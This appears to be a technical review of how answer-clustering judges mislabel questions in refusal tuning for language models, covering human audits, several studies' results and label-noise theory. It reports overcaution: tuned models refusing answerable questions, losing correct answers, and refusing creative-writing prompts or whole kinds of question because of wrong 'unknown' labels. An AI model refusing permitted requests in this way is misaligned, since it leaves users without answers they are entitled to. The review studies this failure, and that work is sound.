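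Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for answers that this grader judged inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times at a temperature of 2 and reviewed the cases where its verdicts disagreed most. Nearly correct numbers were a recurring pattern, such as an answer of 180 stars an hour when the reference was 200. Such a high temperature exaggerates the inconsistency, but it shows where an LLM judge lacks a clear standard. At a temperature near zero the verdicts would be more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

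They replaced the rule with an explicit range for each reference answer. Their guidelines depend on the size and kind of the number:

| Kind of number | Accepted range | Share of the numeric questions they classified |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | exact match | 44% |
| Medium quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | about ±1% | 42% |
| Large quantities, above roughly 10,000 | about ±5% | 6% |
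| Codes, identifiers and faulty values | excluded | 8% |

Under the new ranges, any number from 8,199 to 8,365 is marked correct for a question whose answer is 8,282 volunteers. The old grader had marked 8,333 wrong. For a height of 1.73 metres, the range is 1.72 to 1.74, so 1.75 is marked wrong. With the new ranges, the F1-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions, equivalent to about 20 answers.

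Either rule would need changes before it could group samples, because both rely on a reference answer and refusal tuning has none. The natural substitute is the first answer in each cluster. Under the original rule, a cluster that starts with "120k" would then include 124k, but one that starts with "124k" would exclude 120k, because "124k" is stated to three figures. Requiring a match in both directions removes the asymmetry but reduces the rule to exact equality. The newer rule has a milder version of this problem at the boundaries between its tolerance bands. A cluster that starts with 10,100 has a 5% range and includes 9,700, while one that starts with 9,700 has a 1% range and excludes 10,100. The newer rule's exact match for small counts would work for grouping without changes.

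In one experiment, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and grouped the answers by matching their text, to see whether frequent answers are more often correct. This method would count "120k" and "120,000" as different answers, so it could understate a model's consistency on numeric questions.

### Ten figures for one city

This invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Ten samples give the population of a city as 240,000, 246,000, 248,000, 252,000, 256,000, 260,000 and 264,000 once each, "250,000" twice, and "a quarter of a million" once. Each rule groups them as follows.

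| Equivalence judge | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Label at 0.25 | Label at 0.50 | Label at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match of the text | 2 and eight single answers | 2.16 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Exact match of the value | 3 and seven single answers | 1.97 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 5% tolerance, 252,000 comes first | 10 | 0 | known | known | known |
| 5% tolerance, 250,000 comes first | 9, 1 | 0.33 | unknown | known | known |
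| 5% tolerance, 264,000 comes first | 6, 4 | 0.67 | unknown | unknown | known |
| LLM judge that treats different figures as different answers | 3 and seven single answers | 1.97 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| LLM judge that accepts rough agreement | 10 | 0 | known | known | known |

With the 5% tolerance and a threshold of 0.50, the label is "known" in 60% of random orderings and "unknown" in 40%. If 250,000 came first and the judge read it as having two significant digits, the original SimpleQA rule would put six of the ten answers in its cluster. The entropy would be between 0.90 and 1.23, depending on the order of the other four, so the label would be "unknown" at all three thresholds.

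The LLM judge appears twice because its verdict depends on the prompt. Prompts usually ask whether one answer entails the other, which favours the strict reading, since a population of 250,000 does not entail one of 252,000. Telling the judge to ignore minor differences favours the loose reading. If the prompt doesn't mention numbers, the judge may apply the strict reading to some pairs and the loose reading to others.

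None of these labels is clearly right, because the model can estimate the city's size but can't reliably give the exact figure. A "known" label could train it to answer "252,000", which appears in only one sample. As in the Texas example, a coarser target such as "about 250,000" would be better.

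## How often the clusters are wrong when people check them

Worked examples and diagnostic pairs show which answers a judge tends to group wrongly, but not how often such answers turn up among ordinary samples. To measure that, people have to group sampled answers by meaning themselves and compare their groups with the judge's clusters. Few researchers have done this, and they have measured different things.

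### The first checks

Kuhn and colleagues checked their DeBERTa classifier by hand because, to their knowledge, nobody had used two-way entailment to group answers to questions before. They judged whether the answers meant the same thing in 300 samples from TriviaQA and 300 from CoQA, all generated by a 13-billion-parameter model. The classifier was right on 92.7% of the TriviaQA samples, which is 22 mistakes. For CoQA, the appendix gives 95.3%, or 14 mistakes, but the main text gives 95.5%, which isn't a whole number of samples out of 300.

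These figures have a margin of error of two to three points, and they do not separate missed matches from false matches. They also depend on how many of the answers matched. On CoQA, the larger model that Kuhn and colleagues studied gave answers with fewer than two distinct meanings per question on average, so most pairs of answers probably meant the same thing. A classifier that always replied "same" might also have scored well.

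Accuracy also depends on the sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 100 verdicts on answers sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and found that only 61% were right, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures. Tjandra and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1, so neither figure clearly applies to their clusters.

Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their judge partly for its agreement with human raters. They found that DeBERTa had slightly lower recall than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it missed more true entailments. Under the two-way rule, each missed entailment can cause a split error. When they used DeBERTa to compare claims from biographies, they compensated for this with the looser one-way rule.

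A judge that agrees with human raters on entailment can still produce bad labels. In one example from the same paper, the model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The judge put them in different clusters, and the method flagged the question as one on which the model was making things up. A human rater asked whether "1998" entails "1 October 1998" would also have said no, so the judge would have been marked correct on both answers even though the question was wrongly flagged. Farquhar and colleagues describe the distinction as probably irrelevant in this context.

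### A hundred answers to each question

A more direct check is to have a person sort the answers into clusters, without using entailment. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) did this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They wanted questions with several right answers, so they asked GPT-4-turbo to write some with a set number of correct answers between 1 and 50. For example, "Name a continent on Earth" has seven correct answers, while "Name all the continents on Earth" has one, the full list. An annotator counted the correct answers to each question and removed duplicates and questions with only one correct answer. The remaining 131 questions form a dataset called POTATO. GPT-4o-mini then answered each question 100 times, and an annotator sorted the answers by meaning.

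McCabe and colleagues compared this sorting with three kinds of automatic clustering:

- The LLM judge was GPT-4o-mini, with the entailment prompt from Farquhar and colleagues. OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then, so the judge that had agreed well with human raters was no longer available.
- The NLI classifier was a newer version of DeBERTa, which read the answers without the question.
- The embedding methods turned each answer into a vector. DBSCAN joined answers whose vectors lay within a set radius of each other, and HDBSCAN worked without a fixed radius.

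The table gives three measures of how closely each method matched the annotator. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the method and the annotator either both grouped together or both kept apart. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one grouping reveals about the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Fowlkes–Mallows index (FMI) ignores pairs that both kept apart. It combines the share of the method's grouped pairs that the annotator also grouped with the share of the annotator's grouped pairs that the method also grouped.

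| Method | Several meanings: agreement | NMI | FMI | One meaning: agreement | NMI | FMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| NLI classifier | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.075 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
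| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

The columns on the left cover questions where the annotator found several meanings among the 100 answers. On these, both the LLM judge and the NLI classifier disagreed with the annotator on about one pair in six. Embeddings did nearly as well when the radius was small, but at the widest radius they disagreed on one pair in three. Anyone using embeddings would have to find the right radius, which is hard to confirm without hand-sorted answers.

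### Questions on which every answer meant the same

The columns on the right matter more for split errors. They cover questions where the annotator put all 100 answers in a single cluster, presumably because the model kept giving the same one of several right answers. Every pair of answers to such a question belongs together, so pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the method kept together. The LLM judge separated 20% of the pairs and the NLI classifier 11%.

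How many labels this would change depends on how the separated pairs are spread over the questions. Suppose every question had the same share of separated pairs, with one large cluster and every other answer in a cluster of its own. With the NLI classifier, the large cluster would hold 94% of the answers, and all ten samples would come from it 56% of the time. With the LLM judge, it would hold 89% of the answers, and all ten would come from it 33% of the time. At a threshold of 0.25, one answer outside the large cluster is enough to label a question "unknown", so 44% of questions would get that label with the classifier and 67% with the judge. If each method instead broke up a few questions completely and left the rest intact, only 11% and 20% would. The averages alone aren't enough to narrow these ranges.

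The average NMI may indicate how often a method splits answers that share one meaning. When the annotator finds one cluster, the NMI is 0 if the method finds more than one. If the method also finds one, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is usually counted as a perfect score of 1. The average on these questions would therefore be the share that the method left whole, which is 71% for the LLM judge and 61% for the NLI classifier. The methods would then have split 29% and 39% of the single-meaning questions. This is an inference from the published averages that McCabe and colleagues do not make.

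Those shares would also overstate the problem for refusal tuning, because 100 answers give far more chances for a split than ten. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly leaving out each answer, it would split 63% of single-meaning questions with 100 answers but only 10% with ten.

One reason to doubt the inference is that the NMI falls from 0.65 to 0.25 as the DBSCAN radius widens. A wider radius joins more answers, so when a question's answers all share one true meaning, it should more often put them in a single cluster, and the NMI should rise. A fall would be expected on questions with several meanings, where a wide radius joins answers that differ. So either the single-meaning group contains other questions too, or the NMI follows a different convention. The two works that McCabe and colleagues cite for the NMI define it differently.

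The other reason is that the NLI classifier's three scores are hard to reconcile. If there is one true cluster, a question's FMI is the square root of its pairwise agreement. The classifier split 39% of questions and separated 11% of all pairs, so it separated about 28% of the pairs on the average split question. If the split questions were roughly alike, the FMI would average about 0.94, but the published value is 0.89. That would require an odd mixture, with some split questions broken up almost completely and the others nearly intact. The LLM judge's scores are consistent with each other. If there is one true cluster, the judge split fewer questions than the classifier but separated more than two thirds of the pairs on each one it split.

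I would therefore put little weight on 29% and 39% as estimates. Recomputing the scores from the hand-sorted answers would settle the matter.

### Questions with many right answers

POTATO also shows that a question can get the wrong label even when the clusters are perfect. Suppose ten samples for "Name a continent on Earth" name three continents twice each and the other four once each. Every answer is right, and the clusters are exactly what the annotator would have made. But the semantic entropy is 1.89, so the question is labeled "unknown" at seven of the nine thresholds that Tjandra and colleagues tried, and tuning then trains the model to abstain on it.

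This error comes from treating disagreement among the sampled answers as ignorance. A perfect judge would give the same label, so it isn't a label flip in the sense used so far. A question in POTATO asking for any piece of music by Beethoven has 722 possible right answers, the most in the dataset. But McCabe and colleagues found only a low correlation across questions between how many right answers exist and how many the model gives.

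On questions with many right answers, a merge error can even improve the label, because it lowers an entropy that was misleadingly high. Error rates measured on POTATO are therefore a poor guide to the damage to expect on a trivia set with one answer per question. Someone preparing training data could avoid the problem by leaving out these questions, but would first have to recognise them.

In their main experiments, McCabe and colleagues took the clusters as given and studied a different error. With only ten samples, some meanings don't appear, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. They correct for this with a method from ecology for estimating unseen species, which uses the number of single-member clusters to estimate how much is missing. The correction brought the estimates closer to the entropy measured with 100 samples for all five models and all four datasets.

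Split errors often produce such single-member clusters. If the judge wrongly separates one of ten equivalent answers, the ordinary entropy is 0.33. The established correction on which McCabe and colleagues modelled theirs raises it to 0.53, because it treats the stray answer as evidence of further meanings that the sample missed. With a threshold of 0.50, the split error alone would not change the question's label, but the correction would. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that misses many matches can push the final estimate up, so the two biases work against each other.

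### An audit of merged pairs

*Anchor and Check* looked for the opposite mistake. It had eight models answer 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and used an NLI classifier to find answers that meant the same in different words. The classifier was a small version of DeBERTa, because a larger one would have been too slow for the 297,463 pairs to be compared. It merged 9,812 pairs. One person then read a random 200 of these:

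| Verdict | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 175 | "yale" and "yale university" |
| Debatable | 9 | – |
| Clearly wrong | 16 | "kiwano" and "kiwi" |

In a sample of 200, 16 merges were clearly wrong, which puts the rate at roughly 5% to 13% after allowing for sampling error. Ten of the 16 joined short, unrelated names from TriviaQA, such as "bagpuss" (a cloth cat on British children's television) and "casper". According to the paper, a larger classifier should avoid most of these.

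The paper also measured how entailment affected the ranking of questions. Its usual rule counts two short answers as equal if they match apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. Adding the entailment classifier lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy over ten samples from 0.822 to 0.807. The largest drop, from 0.828 to 0.802, came when half of the ten samples were from a second model.

Most of the classifier's merges are right, but using it makes the ranking worse, probably because of where the wrong merges happen. A wrong merge requires two different answers to the same question, which occur mostly when the model is guessing. Merging them lowers the entropy of a question that should score high. The correct merges help less, because answers this short have few paraphrases to catch. This explanation is a conjecture, as the paper includes no test of how wrong merges affect each method.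 The audit also gives no estimate of split errors, because nobody checked the pairs that the classifier kept apart.

### Three rates for one judge

The 92.7% from Kuhn and colleagues and the 92% of merges that were not clearly wrong measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that NLI classifiers are right about 92% of the time. The same classifier could score very differently on the two measures.

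In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of answers, 100 pairs have the same meaning. A judge merges 50 pairs, 46 of them correctly, so only 8% of its merges are wrong. It also correctly keeps 896 pairs apart, which brings its overall accuracy to 94.2%. But it finds only 46 of the 100 matching pairs, so it would split the answers to many questions that the model answers consistently. This judge would look good in an audit of merges or a test of overall accuracy, but a test on questions whose sampled answers all mean the same thing would reveal the missed matches.

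| Study | Source of the answers | Judge | What a person checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | One model on TriviaQA and CoQA | Large DeBERTa | 300 samples per dataset, same meaning or not | 92.7% and 95.3% right |
| McCabe and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini on POTATO | GPT-4o-mini, newer DeBERTa | All 100 answers to each of 131 questions | 80% and 89% of pairs kept together where all answers meant the same |
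| *Anchor and Check* | Eight models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open | Small DeBERTa | 200 merged pairs | 8% clearly wrong |

The studies differ in their answers as well as their measures. Answers in POTATO are a word or a few words long, and those in *Anchor and Check* are just as short, so neither study gives much evidence about full sentences, where Tjandra and colleagues saw the largest differences between judges. None of the three reports the share of questions whose label changes when a person's clusters replace the judge's, which is the figure that matters most for abstention training. McCabe and colleagues have the data to compute it for POTATO, and would only need to draw ten answers repeatedly from each hundred.

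### How far people agree with one another

*Anchor and Check* reports that its audit had a single rater, so the measured error rate includes that person's own errors and preferences.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) uses entailment to cluster claims made by language models. Two annotators rated how well the claims in a cluster belonged together on a scale from 1 to 5, for 100 cases, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. They also judged whether a claim was missing from a cluster in 360 cases, and agreed on 87% of them. The researchers held a discussion and brought in a third annotator before using the labels. The standard was loose, since claims belonged together if they shared at least one piece of information. Sorting short answers to a factual question should be easier. Still, if two people differ on one such case in eight, a judge that differs from one annotator on one pair in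 six may not be much worse than a second annotator.

Using several raters helps but is expensive, so such checks tend to be small. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) used the majority verdict of three people on whether one step of a solution entailed another, but for only 55 pairs. With so few pairs, a judge that is right 90% of the time could easily score anywhere from 82% to 98%.

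Some disagreement would remain with any number of raters. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, calls the clustering of free-form answers "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings can be valid, depending on wording and level of abstraction. It adds that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping. That is a fair defence when entropy is used to compare groups of questions, as in that study. It is weaker when each question gets a hard label, because two reasonable groupings of the BSkyB answers can give entropies on opposite sides of the threshold.

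### LLM judges and NLI classifiers

NLI classifiers and LLM judges seem to be about equally good on short answers. On POTATO, the NLI classifier kept more equivalent answers together than GPT-4o-mini, and McCabe and colleagues used it for the rest of their experiments because it was cheaper. Farquhar and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their DeBERTa missed more entailments than the LLM judges. Answer length may explain the difference, because their main experiments used full-sentence answers, and they too preferred DeBERTa for the short claims in biographies. The results of Tjandra and colleagues also fit this explanation, since their DeBERTa labels did harm on full sentences.

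Newer LLM judges may do better than GPT-4o-mini. In each of 30 tasks in *COMPREHEND* (2026), at least three crowd workers and GPT-5.4 mini scored how well three responses followed from a shared prompt. The model's scores correlated with the workers' more strongly than the workers' scores did with one another. However, the researchers had first removed poor work by hand and then used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to identify unreliable workers, which could have favored workers who score like a language model. Even a model whose graded scores correlate highly with people's could still make mistakes on the yes-or-no decisions that clustering needs.

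Small classifiers and LLM judges make different kinds of mistakes. A small classifier has little knowledge of the world, so it can treat two cartoon-like names as equivalent. An LLM judge probably has enough knowledge to distinguish Bagpuss from Casper. This knowledge also helps when two answers describe one thing in different terms, such as a person's name and a title that only that person held. But an LLM judge could also repeat the sampled model's errors. If both treat two drugs as the same, the judge will merge answers that name them. The risk is greatest when the same model generates and judges the answers, as GPT-4o-mini did on POTATO. McCabe and colleagues did not test for this, so how often it happens remains unknown.

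An LLM judge's groupings also depend on its prompt. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the model to ignore hedging, and its worked example groups "I guess Paris is the capital of France" with the plain statement. A judge asked strictly about entailment might separate them, as the classifier did with the hedged answer about Earth. A prompt's instructions can also conflict. The prompt in *Calibrated?* tells the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Lisinopril and enalapril are different drugs of the same class, so the first instruction groups them and the second separates them. *Calibrated?* left extensive checking by human experts to future work, so nobody knows which instruction the model tended to follow. An NLI classifier takes no such instructions, but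 small changes to the format of its input can also shift its scores.

The order of the answers could affect either kind of judge. The two-way rule gives some protection against a preference for whichever answer comes first, because the judge sees each pair in both orders and has to find entailment both times. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* loses this protection by using a prompt that lists all the answers and asks for a cluster number for each. This takes one call instead of up to 90 for ten answers, and the clusters can't contradict one another, but an answer's place in the list might influence which cluster it gets. Reshuffling the samples and counting how many labels change would test any judge for order effects with little compute.

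LLM judges on a hosted service may also give different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated. *Anchor and Check* ran the same prompts twice at temperature zero on eight hosted models, and the answer changed on 7.7% of items, ranging from 2.4% for the steadiest model to 12.3% for the least steady. Those were answers to questions, and one-word entailment verdicts would probably vary less. But labelling one question can take dozens of verdicts, and a single changed verdict can be enough to move the question across a low threshold. Two runs of the same pipeline on the same samples could then produce different training sets.

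## What happened when abstention training changed its entailment model

None of these hand checks tested how grouping errors affect a trained model. Tjandra and colleagues came closest by grouping the same sampled answers separately with a DeBERTa classifier and with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, then tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each set of labels.

They drew 2,000 training questions and 500 test questions from each of TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD and BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions. They removed the passages that come with TriviaQA and SQuAD, so the model had to answer from memory. A fifth training set combined the training questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and Natural Questions. The model answered in two formats, a single complete sentence and as few words as possible.

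For each format, training set and judge, they picked the best of their nine thresholds on the test questions, then trained three more models at that threshold and averaged the results. Because they used the same test questions to choose the threshold and to report the score, results on the training source are slightly inflated for every method that has a threshold. R-Tuning takes its labels from reference answers and has no threshold, so it doesn't get this advantage.

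### A score for answers and refusals together

The accuracy-engagement distance (AED), the score defined earlier, measures how far a model is from one that answers every question correctly, so lower is better. (One sentence in the paper has this backwards and calls the AED largest when every answer is right, but the formula is clear.)

Tjandra and colleagues justify the score with an example of 2,500 questions. One model answers all of them and gets 1,750 right. Another answers only ten and gets seven right. Both are right on 70% of the questions they answer, but the AED separates them:

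$$\sqrt{\frac{750^2 + 750^2}{2 \cdot 2500^2}} = 0.30 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 2493^2}{2 \cdot 2500^2}} \approx 0.71$$

A model that answers every question has an AED equal to its error rate, and a model that refuses every question has an AED of 0.707. A model that knows fewer than about 29% of the answers would therefore score better by refusing every question than by answering them all.

### The results with each judge

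The table gives the average AED for each set of labels. "Same source" means the test questions came from the collection used for training, and "other sources" means they came from a different collection.

| Answer format and test questions | LLM judge | NLI classifier | Exact text (R-Tuning-U) | Reference answers (R-Tuning) | Untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, same source | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.521 | 0.399 | 0.380 |
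| Short answers, same source | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.438 | 0.469 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, other sources | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.541 | 0.438 | 0.425 |
| Short answers, other sources | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.485 | 0.508 | 0.525 |

With sentence-length answers, the LLM judge's labels helped and the classifier's labels did harm on other sources, just as on the training source. With short answers, the two judges did equally well on the training source, and the LLM judge did slightly better on other sources.

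The gain from the better judge is modest, a reduction of about 4% on sentences compared with the untuned model. Tjandra and colleagues report a reduction of up to 30.1%, but that compares the LLM judge with exact text matching, which did more harm than any other method.

For sentence answers, the LLM judge's labels gave a lower AED than the other judge's in 15 of the 18 pairings of a training set with a test set. In the three exceptions, the models were trained on another dataset and tested on TriviaQA, and the untuned model beat both tuned models.

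A different threshold would probably not have fixed the classifier's problems. When Tjandra and colleagues plotted right against wrong answers on other sources for every threshold, the models tuned on the LLM judge's labels formed a frontier above all the other methods for sentence answers, but no method stood out for short answers. But each point comes from a single training run, and they say they would like to repeat the runs.

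### Most of the gap comes from biomedical sentences

The results behind the average differ widely between sources. These are the results for sentence answers when the training and test questions came from the same source.

| Source | LLM judge | NLI classifier | Exact text | Untuned model | Classifier minus LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.187 | 0.201 | 0.261 | 0.202 | 0.014 |
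| SQuAD | 0.543 | 0.555 | 0.629 | 0.588 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0.418 | 0.440 | 0.556 | 0.426 | 0.022 |
| BioASQ | 0.353 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.354 | 0.085 |
| Pooled set | 0.319 | 0.421 | 0.506 | 0.328 | 0.102 |

BioASQ and the pooled set, which contains BioASQ, account for about 80% of the average gap between the judges. The other three gaps are small given the test size, since an accuracy near 65% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points.

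The two judges scored about the same on short answers to BioASQ questions (0.397 and 0.395), so biomedical vocabulary alone does not explain the gap. The gap appears when the same facts are given in sentences. Exact matching also hurt results most on BioASQ sentences, so the wording of those answers probably varies a great deal, and a classifier that misses paraphrases would split many of them into separate clusters. Split errors would be expected to produce this gap, but nobody checked the clusters for them.

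The AED figures also allow a rough estimate of how many correct answers the tuned models lost. Suppose the untuned model answered every BioASQ question, so that it got about 65% right, and suppose tuning did not increase the number of wrong answers. An AED of 0.438 then means that the model tuned on the classifier's labels got between 38% and 49% right. For the LLM judge's labels, the range is 50% to 65%. On these assumptions, tuning on the classifier's labels lowered the share of correct answers by at least 15 points, which is the kind of loss that wrong "unknown" labels cause.

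Surprisingly, even the best of the nine thresholds for the classifier did much worse than no tuning. At a threshold of 2.25, a question is labeled "unknown" only if all ten answers are in separate clusters, so a good judge would leave nearly every question labeled answerable. Unless the training runs were very noisy, the classifier must have put all ten answers in different clusters for many questions that the model could answer.

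### Exact matching as the extreme case

R-Tuning-U is equivalent to the pipeline with a judge that recognises no paraphrases, so it makes almost no merge errors and every possible split error. Ten full-sentence answers sampled at a temperature of 1 will rarely match word for word, so the entropy is close to its maximum whether or not the model knows the fact.

On BioASQ, the trained model had an AED of 0.654, close to the 0.707 of a model that refuses everything. By the same rough estimate as before, 8% to 15% of its answers were correct, down from about 65%. On short answers, where the wording hardly varies, exact matching did only 0.010 worse than the LLM judge.

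On sentence answers from the same source, the classifier's average lies about 30% of the way from the LLM judge's average to that of exact matching. This 30% is not the rate at which the classifier splits paraphrases, because the classifier also merges some answers that differ in meaning, each method had its own threshold, and the LLM judge presumably splits some paraphrases too.

### What the comparison leaves open

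Tjandra and colleagues did not compare either judge's clusters with a person's. They also did not count the questions that the two judges labeled differently, which would have been easy because both judges grouped the same samples. Without that count, readers can tell that the classifier's labels were worse but not how many were wrong.

Apart from accuracy, the judges also differ in that the LLM judge's prompt includes worked examples with trivia answers, many in full sentences like those it had to compare, while the classifier had no such help. One example applies a lenient standard, labeling "It is in Queensland, in Western Australia" as entailing "Queensland". Testing a smaller LLM with the same prompt, or the large one without the examples, would show how much the prompt contributes.

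Tjandra and colleagues suspect that the untuned model sometimes still did better because the training was small in scale. A model with more capacity might learn the correct labels better, but it might also memorise the wrong ones.

The model that graded the answers was also an equivalence judge, an untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It is much smaller than the 70-billion-parameter judge, and nobody compared its grades with human grades. If it tends to reject long correct answers, it understates both every model's accuracy on sentence-length answers and how many correct answers refusing loses.

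The clustering code in the paper's appendix also contains an indexing error. When it finds a match, it counts the matching answer's position from the wrong starting point and so adds the wrong answer to the cluster. The tenth answer always ends up alone, so even ten equivalent answers would form clusters of nine and one. Their entropy would be 0.325, and a threshold of 0.25 would therefore label every question "unknown". Other errors in the code would stop it from running at all, so the researchers must have used a different version, which may not have this mistake. Even if it did, the mistake would affect both judges, so it does not explain the gap between them.

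### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

The judge's errors come in blocks, which may make them easier for a model to learn than scattered errors. The theory of learning from wrong labels helps explain why. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates two cases. Under random noise, every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being flipped, with $\eta$ below one half. Under question-dependent noise, the chance varies between examples.

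Random noise is fairly harmless given enough data. Let $R(h)$ be the share of questions on which a rule $h$ is really wrong. The rule disagrees with a noisy label if the label is right and the rule is wrong, or if the label is wrong and the rule is right. The total disagreement is therefore

$$(1-\eta)\,R(h) + \eta\,(1 - R(h)) = \eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,R(h)$$

A rule's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with $R(h)$, so the rule that fits those labels best is still the best rule. With 10% of labels flipped, a rule that errs on 10% of questions disagrees with 18% of the labels, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 26%. Noise shrinks this difference between rules, so learning needs more examples. In the bound Diochnos proves, the number needed grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. With 20% of labels flipped, 2,000 questions would be as useful as about 720 clean ones. This is only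 a guide, because the theorem covers an idealised search over a fixed set of rules, not the fine-tuning of a language model.

Under a fixed threshold, split errors flip labels only from "known" to "unknown", so they are not random in this sense even when they are scattered. If they mislabel a share $\eta$ of the questions the model knows, the penalty for refusing such a question is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, while the penalty for answering one it doesn't know stays the same. A model that has to compromise between the two will then lean towards refusing.

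Errors concentrated on one kind of question can be worse. Diochnos discusses Massart noise, in which the flip rate depends on the example but always stays below one half. With an equivalence judge, the flip rate can exceed that limit. In the earlier example of a judge that never matches the short wording with the long one, the label was wrong about 98% of the time at a threshold of 0.50.

In one hypothetical case, the model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 training questions. Of those 600, 100 have answers that can be worded in two ways, and the judge wrongly labels 98 of these "unknown". In a second case, the judge also makes 98 mistakes, but they are spread evenly over the 600.

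| Rule the model could learn | Disagreements, mistakes on one kind of question | Disagreements, mistakes spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only what it does not know | 98 | 98 |
| Also refuse every question that invites two wordings | 2 | 166 |

The correct rule fits the labels better when the mistakes are scattered, but if they are concentrated in one kind of question, refusing every question of that kind fits almost perfectly. More training data would not help, because the extra questions would carry the same mistake. The tuned model would then refuse questions for a reason unrelated to what it knows, such as whether the answer tends to be a phrase or a name.

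### Is there evidence for refusal by type?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge's mistakes teach a model to refuse a kind of question, though there is evidence for some of the steps in that process.

Refusal tuning does pick up general patterns. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted the wrong answers of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B by whether the model drew on something it had learned about the subject. For prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", they blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predicted next word changed. They called an error associated if the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, and unassociated if it changed less. An unassociated error meant that the model had little learned information about the subject to use and was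 making up a plausible answer.

They then tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors, with a refusal as the target, and 1,000 correct answers, left unchanged. The tuned model refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions the original model had answered correctly. When they trained on associated errors instead, the model refused 33% of questions with associated errors and 23.5% of those with unassociated errors. Their explanation is that unassociated errors look alike inside the model, which gives it a pattern to learn, while associated errors are spread out and overlap with correct answers.

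With labels from clusters, a kind of question that the judge keeps mislabelling could supply the shared pattern that tuning seems to generalise from. But the pattern has to show up in the model's internal representation of the question, and a tendency to answer in two wordings may not. Their labels came from reference answers, so clustering did not cause the loss of 29.5% of good answers. Any measurement of the harm from split errors would have to subtract that kind of loss.

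Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, report a case where refusals spread to a kind of request that the model should have answered. They rewrote the answers in a general instruction-tuning set so that a small model, Qwen3-4B, would train only on claims it already knew. For each claim, gpt-5-mini wrote five questions, Qwen3-4B answered each one twice, and gpt-5-mini judged whether each answer entailed or contradicted the claim. A claim counted as "known" if at least two questions got an entailing answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. When cutting the unknown claims left too little of an answer, they made the training target a refusal.

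On a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, the tuned model refused more of the unanswerable ones than a model given ordinary tuning (79.1% against 50.7% on one of the three parts). Its refusals were also less accurate, with 62.6% falling on unanswerable questions, against 67.7% for ordinary tuning. In a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, most of them creative-writing tasks. These need few facts, so missing knowledge is an unlikely reason to refuse them. My guess is that some refusals come from the pipeline counting the rules of a literary form, such as the three lines of a haiku, as knowledge, since wrongly labeling such a claim "unknown" could lead to a refusal in training. Becker and colleagues do not trace the refusals to the entailment check. They used gpt-5-mini for every step and suggest trying several such models, or human audits, to find out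 how much the results depend on that choice.

In Tjandra and colleagues' results, tuning on Natural Questions with the classifier's labels did little harm on Natural Questions (0.440 against 0.426 untuned) but a lot on BioASQ (0.404 against 0.318). Refusal seems to have spread to a different kind of question. Clustering mistakes may have contributed, since the LLM judge's labels did no harm on BioASQ (0.318). But the spread does not require them, because R-Tuning, which uses no clusters, scored 0.403 on the same test.

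### Wrong "known" labels

The other direction has better evidence. Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals in training fixed at 302 and varied the factual claims in the remaining 1,777 answers, so that the model already knew all, half or none of them. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims refused 214 requests, the one trained on an even mix refused 13, and the one trained only on unknown claims refused 4. The share of true claims in the answers fell from 51.8% for the first model to 39.5% for the second and 39.1% for the third.

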